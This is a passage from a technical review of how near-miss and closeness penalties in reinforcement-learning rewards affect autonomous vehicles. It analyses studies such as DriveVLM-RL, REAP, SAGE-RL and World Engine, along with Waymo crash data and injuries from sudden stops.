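The retrained policy therefore outputs a path curvature κ and a target speed instead of pedal and steering commands. Each vehicle then calculates its own steering angle:

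steering angle = arctan(wheelbase × κ)

For a turn with a 10 m radius, the curvature κ is 0.1 per metre and the van turns its wheels by 20°. A conventional speed controller operates the pedals. Calibrating the camera and controls took about 30 minutes and required no real driving data.

Huang and colleagues first trained each policy for about a million steps with the new controls and the exact map, then for another 500,000 steps with the converted map. Training was unstable when they changed the controls and the map at once. The table shows how much the conversions reduced DriveVLM-RL's performance in simulation, with the published averages turned into counts out of 30 drives.

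| Version tested in CARLA | Reached goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact map, original controls | 17 | 6 |
| Exact map, new controls | 11 | 9 |
| Converted map, new controls | 8 | 9 |
| Converted map, original policy without retraining | 6 | 6 |

The policy used in the van succeeded about half as often as the original. It beat the unadapted policy by only two drives in 30, which could easily be due to chance, but the unadapted policy's commands would not have worked in the van.

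The paper also proves a lower limit on how much reward the van will collect. Reward can fall short of the simulated amount because of errors in the map, errors in the controls and a remaining difference δ between the converted maps in training and on the road. If the reward at each step lies between −R and R, the allowance for δ is

2Rδ ÷ (1 − γ)²

With their discount factor γ of 0.98, the limit is 5,000Rδ. But any policy's discounted total reward lies between −50R and 50R, so the limit rules nothing out once δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.02. They did not estimate δ for the van. The limit also applies to reward, which doesn't measure clearance unless it penalizes closeness.

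### What the van did

Huang and colleagues tested both policies on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on one day in December 2025. Each policy drove each of three scenarios 20 times. Software capped the speed at 15 km/h, and the van mostly moved at 1 to 3 m/s. A run counted as a success if the van finished in time and the safety driver did not step in.

| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
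| Following another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a parked vehicle and cones | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the driver intervened in 4 runs with DriveVLM-RL and 16 with VLM-RL. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this wide would come up less than once in 1,000 such comparisons.

In simulation, the converted policies had performed almost equally well. One succeeded in 8 of 30 drives and had 9 collisions, while the other succeeded in 6 of 30 and had 8 collisions. Success rates were higher on the street because the tasks were easier. The CARLA routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, and 13 of DriveVLM-RL's 30 drives ended when it ran a red light.

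The van trials compare two rewards on a real vehicle, but DriveVLM-RL adds a vision-language model's description of the hazard rather than a near-miss term. Huang and colleagues conclude that this addition made the van safer, which is plausible, but they trained each converted policy only once.

A replay of recorded images raises another doubt. In frames from the stop-sign scenario, DriveVLM-RL output a target speed of 32.4 km/h with no hazard present and 30.0 km/h with one. Both are far above the 15 km/h cap, so that reduction alone would not have slowed the van. The van did slow smoothly to a stop in the live runs, possibly because the policy output much lower speeds as the van got closer. Huang and colleagues treat the replay only as a check that the policy responds to hazards.

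### Two penalties for parking

In *REAP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a parking policy with penalties that depend directly on nearby obstacles. They scanned four car parks and one mechanical parking slot (a narrow platform with side panels) and rebuilt them in simulation using Gaussian splatting. The policy receives images from cameras around the car and chooses a speed and steering angle for the next half-second.

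The first penalty looks at the path the car would follow during that half-second. The paper describes it in words and doesn't give its scale, but it amounts to

r = −w × (length of path in collision ÷ total length of path)

If the car is about to move 50 cm, the ratio is 0.8 if it would hit a pillar after 10 cm and 0.2 if it would hit the pillar after 40 cm. A path that misses the pillar by 1 cm gets no penalty, so this works more like a graded crash penalty than a near-miss penalty.

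The second penalty covers closeness. Let d be the distance in metres from the car's outline to the nearest obstacle, and let

g(d) = (min(d, d₀) ÷ d₀)^τ

with d₀ = 1 m and τ = 0.5, so that g is the square root of the distance up to 1 m. The reward for one move is then

r = g(smallest distance during the move) − g(distance at the start)

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| From 1 m to 50 cm | −0.29 |
| From 50 cm to 10 cm | −0.39 |
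| From 10 cm to contact | −0.32 |
| Staying at 10 cm | 0 |
| From 10 cm back to 50 cm | 0 |

The printed formula includes the starting position when calculating the smallest distance, so the reward can never be positive. Potential-based shaping, which the formula resembles, would give the car a reward of 0.39 for backing away from 10 cm to 50 cm. Because the printed version never offsets the car's earlier penalty, it can change which path is best.

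This penalty also differs from a distance hinge because it applies when the car gets closer, not while it stays close. The mechanical slot is 2.1 m wide and the car about 1.9 m, which leaves roughly 10 cm on each side. Driving in from open space incurs a total penalty of 0.68, however long the car takes. A hinge would add a penalty at every step inside the slot and, with a large enough weight, could teach the car to stay outside, like the car that stopped behind the parked van on a narrow street.

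### Removing the penalties in simulation

Li and colleagues retrained the policy without individual parts and tested each version on 200 simulated attempts at standard parking spaces.

| Version | Parked | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.5% | 11.5% |
| Without the closeness penalty | 73.5% | 16.5% |
| Without the predicted-collision penalty | 77.0% | 15.0% |
| Without random changes to the target position | 66.5% | 25.0% |
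| Without random changes to the cameras | 70.0% | 27.0% |

Without the closeness penalty, collisions rose from 23 to 33. That difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The drop in successful parking is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is harder to explain by chance, though a second training run might still give different figures.

Removing the random changes harmed performance more than removing either penalty did. Without camera variation, a form of domain randomisation, the policy collided more than twice as often as the complete version. None of the versions without a penalty drove the real car.

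### The real car parks

The complete policy made 20 parking attempts at each of five real sites. The table groups the four standard sites by type.

| Site | Attempts | Parked | Collided | Out of time or bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underground garages | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 |
| Surface car parks | 40 | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Mechanical slot | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |

The car collided in 15% of real attempts in the standard spaces, compared with 11.5% in simulation, and in 25% of real attempts in the mechanical slot, compared with 28.5%. With so few real attempts, these differences could be due to chance. The success rate fell more, from 83.5% in simulation to 75% in real attempts for the standard spaces, and from 70% to 55% for the mechanical slot. Li and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to errors in the car's controls that the simulator leaves out.

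They reported no measured clearances. The 10 cm for the mechanical slot is calculated from the widths of the slot and the car, assuming the car is centred. A car that parks without touching anything may have left 20 cm to a pillar or only 2 cm, and the closeness penalty was meant to affect that distance.

The most informative real-car result came from training the policy in three simulators. The researchers kept the car's motion, the cameras and the training procedure as similar as possible, and mainly changed how the simulator drew the scene.

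| Simulator used for training | Parked in simulation | Parked in reality |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's hand-built scenes | 79.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Reconstructed surfaces | 76.0% | 9 of 20 |
| Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 14 of 20 |

The three policies did almost equally well in simulation, but one of them never parked the real car. All three presumably had the same penalties, since the reward was part of the shared training procedure. A closeness penalty could not make up for simulated images that looked too unlike the real car park. The splatting policy's lead over the one trained on reconstructed surfaces is less certain, because a gap of five successes in 20 could be due to chance.

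### A small vehicle that kept learning

In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a method called SAGE-RL on a small ground vehicle indoors. The vehicle drove four courses: through a narrow gap, around a barrier, past an obstacle that crossed its path, and past one that cut in. Its average speeds were between 0.35 and 0.46 m/s, slower than walking.

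The reward pays for getting closer to the goal and for speed, subtracts small amounts for turning, and adds or subtracts 100 for reaching the goal or colliding. A separate safety cost depends on m, the distance in metres to the nearest object in the laser scanner's forward view:

cost = min(1, max(0, (1 − m) ÷ 0.5))

The penalty is zero beyond 1 m, reaches its maximum at 0.5 m, and stays there until contact. In a tight gap, it therefore does not favor a clearance of 40 cm over one of 10 cm.

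A learned model predicts this cost a few steps ahead and combines it with its own uncertainty. Training penalises the policy when the combined signal's average is too high, and the penalty's weight adjusts automatically, like the Lagrange multiplier described earlier. If the signal passes a threshold, an expert controller briefly takes over, and the policy later learns from the expert's actions. The threshold drops in unfamiliar situations.

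SAGE-RL reached the goal in all 80 runs, while plain soft actor-critic, the algorithm it builds on, succeeded in 47. The two methods differ in the safety cost, the expert's help and the learning from that help, so this comparison can't separate their effects. HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections, succeeded in 70 of 80 runs, so expert guidance may explain most of the improvement.

Hu and colleagues kept training the policy on the physical vehicle, so this was not zero-shot transfer either. They show its progress on the crossing-obstacle course over nine rounds of driving and retraining. At first the expert braked hard when the obstacle cut in, and the policy later learned to steer behind it. They built a matching simulation but report no simulated success rates for these courses, so the size of the reality gap is unknown.

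### Preparing a policy for real brakes and steering

Gutiérrez-Moreno, Barea and colleagues (2026), in *A Curriculum Approach to Reduce the Dynamics-Related Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Decision-Making*, concentrated on how the vehicle responds to commands. Their policy makes tactical decisions, and conventional software plans and follows the path. It trains in stages:

1. It learns basic behaviour in SUMO, a fast traffic simulator without realistic vehicle physics.
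2. It continues in CARLA, where cars take time to respond.
3. It continues again in a copy of the real car and test site inside CARLA.
4. It then drives the real car, while the other vehicles exist only in the simulator.

Each training stage uses the same network structure and starts from what the network learned in the previous stage. The policies succeeded in more than 91% of runs in SMARTS, a driving simulator for testing learned policies. In CARLA, they finished the scenarios up to 50% faster than the simulator's autopilot and accelerated more gently. The real car attempted only a controlled merge, not the lane changes, roundabouts and crossroads tested in simulation.

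A policy trained on a simulated car with instant brakes learns to brake late, and training on a simulated copy of the real car should correct this. Gutiérrez-Moreno and colleagues do not study perception errors, and they call the merge a proof of concept.

### When something else can take over

A physical vehicle usually carries software that can overrule the policy. *SafetyNet* (2021), by Vitelli and colleagues, describes an early example that drove on the streets of San Francisco. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving, not by reinforcement learning. A layer of fixed rules checked each plan for collisions and physical feasibility, and replaced plans that failed. The rules prevented 95% of the collisions the planner would have had alone.

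A safety layer, like the braking override that Kumar and colleagues used, becomes part of what a trial measures and can hide the effect of a near-miss penalty. Suppose one policy would collide in 20% of runs and another, trained with a penalty, in 10%. A trial needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If a safety layer prevents 95% of the collisions, the rates fall to 1% and 0.5%, and the trial needs about 4,700 runs of each.

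The van in Madison had a safety layer too. It capped the speed, limited sudden steering and kept the van within 0.8 m of the lane centre, which also restricts how much room the van can give an obstacle. In the published pseudocode, the layer brakes fully when an obstacle comes within a set radius. Huang and colleagues count the driver's interventions but not the layer's, so some successes may be partly due to the layer. The parking car had less protection, and Li and colleagues list deterministic safety filters as future work. Its 17 collisions in 100 attempts therefore reflect the policy itself more directly.

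The safety driver also affects the result. Drivers take over before contact, so an intervention is roughly what one person judges to be a near-miss. A nervous driver takes over earlier and makes the policy look worse, especially if the driver knows which policy is in control.

### What a few dozen runs can prove

If a vehicle collides with probability p in each run, the chance of no collision in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

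p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

After 50 runs with no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 14% for 20 runs and, if the four courses are pooled, 3.7% for the 80 successful runs of SAGE-RL. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a collision.

Even a crash rate of 0.1% per run would be far too high on public roads. If each of the 50 clean runs covers 100 m, the result only rules out collision rates above about one every 1.7 km. The rate in the Michigan crash records used in the Mcity assessment is 3 crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 km, about 300,000 times lower than that limit.

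The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that future driving resembles them. Twenty runs on the same street on the same afternoon share the light, the road surface, the obstacle and the network. If the policy can't recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat, but the person at the crossing wears a bright one, none of the 20 runs will reveal the problem.

Low speed makes every task easier. A car that responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 4 m from 15 km/h, but needs 31 m from 50 km/h. The indoor vehicle travels less than 5 cm during a 0.1 s delay. An error that reduces these vehicles' clearance by a few centimetres could eliminate it entirely at city speeds.

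Counting collisions is also a slow way to test a near-miss penalty. In the van example, the policy that leaves 0.41 m hits one van in 11, but it would still look safe in about one in six 20-pass trials because it would complete them without a collision.

Measuring clearance would give an answer much sooner. The same policy trained with a strong enough hinge aims for 1 m. With 20 passes per policy and an error of 0.3 m on each pass, the 0.59 m difference between the average clearances would be about six times its standard error. A roadside laser scanner could measure clearance without relying on the car's own sensors. Researchers would still need several training runs with each reward.

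## What driving records from public roads can show

A few dozen runs on a quiet street cover a few kilometres, while Waymo's robotaxis had driven about 171 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2025. Records on that scale can show how often a fleet crashes, but measuring the effect of a near-miss penalty would also require records from a second fleet whose software differs only in its reward.

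The closest commercial evidence comes from Huawei, whose driving system is in more than a million vehicles. Researchers at Huawei and several universities trained a version of this system in simulation with a reward that includes time-to-collision.

### Rebuilding the car's own failures

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Engine*, started with software that had learned to drive by imitating people, then trained it further on situations it handled badly. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls this kind of second stage post-training. Its aim is good driving when the car's own actions change what happens next, not a closer match to recordings. The method has four steps:

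1. Run the software on recorded scenes and flag those where its planned path hits something or leaves the road.
2. Rebuild each flagged scene by Gaussian splatting.
3. Change what the other road users do.
4. Train the policy in these scenes by reinforcement learning, with a cost for straying too far from the original policy.

In the third step, a neural network generates the traffic. One technique moves the destination of each nearby vehicle by up to a metre. Another, called an intent attack, gives one of the nearest vehicles a destination within a metre or two of the policy's own. The network then generates the vehicles' paths to their destinations, which may include an aggressive cut-in that isn't in the recorded data.

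For the Huawei system, the researchers mixed a million of these generated clips with five million clips of ordinary driving so that the policy would still be able to handle a normal street. The method can only find kinds of failure that already appear in the recordings.

### What the reward counts as a near-miss

In the version built on nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings, the reward is

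r = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The collision factor is 1 if the car causes no crash, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. The road factor is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. Progress ranges from 0 to 1. The time-to-collision (TTC) term is 1 if the TTC with everyone nearby is above 1 s and 0 otherwise. Comfort is also either 0 or 1.

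| What the car does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full progress, smooth, TTC above 1 s | 1.00 |
| Full progress, smooth, TTC below 1 s | 0.58 |
| Stands still, TTC above 1 s | 0.58 |
| Half progress, hard braking, TTC above 1 s | 0.63 |
| Hits a moving road user | 0 |

A car that makes full progress but has a near-miss therefore gets the same reward as one that stands still. *World Engine* reports that weighting progress and TTC equally helped keep the car from stopping permanently or accelerating through near-misses.

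The term is cruder than the hinges and exponentials used elsewhere. A TTC of 1.1 s scores the same as one of 10 s, so the car gains nothing by widening a margin that already passes. Like other TTC penalties, it doesn't penalize tailgating at matched speed. It also doesn't penalize passing a cyclist on a parallel path with 10 cm to spare. The researchers say the production system keeps the same learning objectives, but they don't confirm that it uses the same weights.

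### Where the 45.5% comes from

According to summaries of this work, the Huawei system had 45.5% fewer cut-in collisions and 15.8% fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Both figures come from simulation. The researchers fed simulated sensor data to the car's own computer in tests of about 20 s each, equivalent to roughly 3,000 km of driving in total. The reductions are relative to the same system before post-training, when it had already learned from 80,000 hours of human driving.

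| Simulated test | Cases | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | TTC events | −13.4% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with static objects | −20.0% |

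All six measures improved, which is encouraging, but the text gives percentages without counts. A 45.5% drop in collisions could easily be chance if they fell from 11 to 6, but almost certainly isn't if they fell from 110 to 60.

The cut-in results are also odd for a policy trained with a TTC term, because collisions fell more than three times as much as TTC events did. The two don't have to fall together, since an avoided collision can still be a near-miss. But these figures give little sign that the car learned to keep much wider margins, and it may mostly have learned to avoid collisions once it was already in a near-miss.

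The researchers acknowledge that their traffic model reproduces the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists less faithfully, which may explain the smaller improvement for these groups. Collisions with them may also be harder to avoid.

*World Engine* compares different training scenes on 288 difficult four-second tests from nuPlan, but it does not compare results with and without the TTC term. A test is a success if the car neither collides nor leaves the road, and a higher progress score means the car got further along its route.

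| Further training on | Success | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Common recordings | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare failures | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of failures | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| The policy's own drives through rebuilt failures | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| The same with varied traffic (full method) | 88.9% | 47.7 |

If all five trained versions used the same reward, as the paper implies, the choice of training scenes determined whether that reward helped. Training on common recordings made the policy worse. The version trained on synthetic replays succeeded almost as often as the full method but made 30% less progress than the original policy, so some of its safety probably came from driving more hesitantly.

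### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

The researchers also drove the post-trained system in an AITO M9, a production car, for about 200 km in Shanghai. They made two daytime runs on urban motorways and elevated roads and one night run on town streets. The safety driver never had to take over. With the original system, the driver intervened once, when another car began to merge and the software tried to accelerate.

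*World Engine* concludes that the improvement transfers from simulation to production vehicles, but a single intervention is far too little evidence to show that. If the two versions were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that the one intervention happened to the original version. The post-trained car slowed early for a cut-in under similar conditions, but it was a different cut-in. Driving 200 km without an intervention is also compatible with a rate of one every 67 km, by the same arithmetic that applies to small trials of other physical vehicles.

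Compared with the Madison trial, this test had less software that could hide the policy's mistakes, because only a light control module stood between the policy and the car. A longer test with this setup and a third version trained without the TTC term would be very informative.

### How often robotaxis crash

The best independent crash comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

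Companies had to report minor scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so before making the comparison, the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Across all companies, only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for the others.

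Judging a crash from its description leaves room for error. But around half of all human crashes go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage. Chance matters less, since with 64 crashes the reduction could plausibly be from 60% to 76% if the mileage and the coding are right.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

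Waymo's own figures through December 2025 show 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. The second figure implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts 38. Both figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show how its cars would drive with a different reward.

### Why the reward can't take the credit

Waymo (2025) reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and attributed this largely to its cars' ability to detect and respond to vehicles running red lights. To do this, the sensors have to pick up the other vehicle, the software has to predict that it won't stop, and the car has to brake in time. The car might have learned when to brake from a near-miss penalty, but it might also have learned from recordings of human drivers or followed a rule that an engineer wrote.

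A simplified formula shows the difficulty:

crashes = dangerous situations × share the policy fails × share the runtime checks miss

Runtime checks are safety layers like the one in the Madison van. The table applies the formula to three invented fleets.

| Fleet | Dangerous situations per million miles | Policy fails | Checks miss | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss penalty | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
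| No penalty, better checks | 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 2 |
| No penalty, easier routes | 500 | 2% | 20% | 2 |

All three fleets have the same crash rate, but only the first used a near-miss penalty, which halved its policy's failures. An outsider who sees only the final column can't tell which one used the penalty. Real systems have more unknowns. Better maps reduce the number of dangerous situations, and better sensors reduce the share that the policy fails. Much can also change with location, as the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco shows.

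Knowing that a company trains in simulation doesn't tell us which kind of penalty it uses, either. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), for example, describes a system that rebuilds and generates street scenes for closed-loop simulation, data synthesis and end-to-end training. A company could use the same scenes to train a policy with either a dense penalty or an event-only one.

A company with a very large fleet could test the penalty on the road by running two versions of its software side by side. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, each version would need about 37 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a penalty that halves the crash rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a penalty that cuts the rate by a fifth, each version would need about 276 million miles, more than Waymo's whole driverless total through 2025. The maps, sensors and checks would also have to stay the same throughout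 the test.

### Harm from sudden stops

A near-miss penalty can also make a car too cautious, so that it brakes when it shouldn't. Crash statistics miss much of the resulting harm. In September 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, the records include at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash, sprains and other injuries.

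According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. After one unexplained stop in Phoenix, a driver couldn't work for more than 150 days. The true number of injuries is probably higher, because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. But nobody can calculate an injury rate without knowing how far the test drivers drove.

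These injuries don't contradict the IIHS result, because the two datasets hardly overlap. The IIHS researchers removed incidents without a real crash, and their crash rate covers only trips without a human driver. Both criteria exclude a test driver whose neck is hurt by a hard stop on an empty road.

Sudden stops can also endanger the people behind. The Washington Times (2024) reported that US regulators had begun investigating Zoox after motorcycles rear-ended two of its cars that had braked suddenly. Waymo's record is better. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, and that its cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did.

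Since Waymo's crashes of all kinds fell by 68%, being rear-ended makes up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as it does of human drivers' crashes. That could be because its cars sometimes brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it, or equally because a careful car can avoid most kinds of crash but can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed individual crashes and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. For example, one stopped on the freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. Streetsblog points out that crash counts leave out incidents in which cars block bike lanes or emergency responders.

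Training with the *World Engine* reward could encourage sudden stops. Hard braking forfeits the comfort term, worth 2/12, but keeping time to collision above 1 s is worth 5/12. In any one step, braking hard to stay above that threshold raises the reward if it loses less than 60% of full progress. Once braking is hard enough to forfeit the comfort term, braking harder carries no further comfort penalty.

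The reward also penalizes only at-fault collisions. *World Engine* defines these for its benchmark as collisions with stationary objects, collisions at the front of the car and some at the side. A car that stops so abruptly that it is hit from behind keeps a collision factor of 1, although it might lose the TTC term just before the impact.

### False alarms and heavy penalties

A sudden stop doesn't show what caused it, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes several causes. Some of the stops that injured test drivers were for debris that wasn't there. Zoox contractors described software that shut down and stopped the car. In Wuhan, a system malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road. Changing a near-miss penalty wouldn't have prevented a shutdown, and in some other cases it would have made the car more dangerous.

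| Cause of the stop | What was really there | Effect of a lower near-miss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| False detection | Nothing | Fewer needless stops, but later braking for real hazards too |
| Penalty too heavy | A harmless object, correctly detected | Removes the stop |
| Wrong prediction | A person or vehicle that was never going to cross | May remove the stop |
| Shutdown | Anything or nothing | None |
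| Real danger | A child in the road | Makes a collision more likely |

Engadget also cites older work from the University of California, Irvine. UC Irvine (2022) describes a course on the UCLA campus where researchers put ordinary objects beside the road. Boxes, bicycles, bins and traffic cones could make a driverless vehicle halt abruptly. Route Fifty's *Roadside objects can trick driverless cars* (2022) reports that the vehicles sometimes stopped permanently on empty roads and at junctions.

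The boxes were real, and a sensor that reported them was working properly. The fault was in how the software responded to them, so this is better evidence of excess caution than a stop for imaginary debris. It still isn't evidence about learned penalties, because a hand-written rule that requires too much clearance would stop a car just as an excessive penalty can.

Even with full access to the car's logs, the two main causes can be hard to separate, because a heavy penalty makes the car more likely to brake for a false detection. Suppose the car is penalized 10 points for a needless hard stop and 1,000 for hitting a real obstacle. If it weighs these correctly, it should brake when the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds 1%. If a near-miss penalty adds another 1,000 points for driving on towards a real obstacle, that threshold falls to 0.5%.

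The second car stops for a shadow that has a 0.7% chance of being an obstacle, but the first does not. To avoid one collision, scored at 1,000, the second car makes about 143 stops, scored at 1,430 in total. An investigator would see that the car stopped for an object that didn't exist and would probably blame the detector, even though the detector's probability estimate was accurate and the penalty caused the stop.

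Training in simulation can make this worse. Many of the policies in the self-play and CARLA experiments received exact positions, so their training included no false detections and didn't teach them that a detection might be false. A strong near-miss penalty then encourages such a policy to brake for every detection.

A company with the logs could replay the stop in simulation. If the car drives on once the phantom object is deleted, the false detection was necessary for the stop. The company could then retrain the policy with a lighter penalty and replay the scene with the phantom still in place. If the car drives on again, either change would have prevented the stop. The company would still have to replay scenes with real hazards before choosing the lighter penalty.
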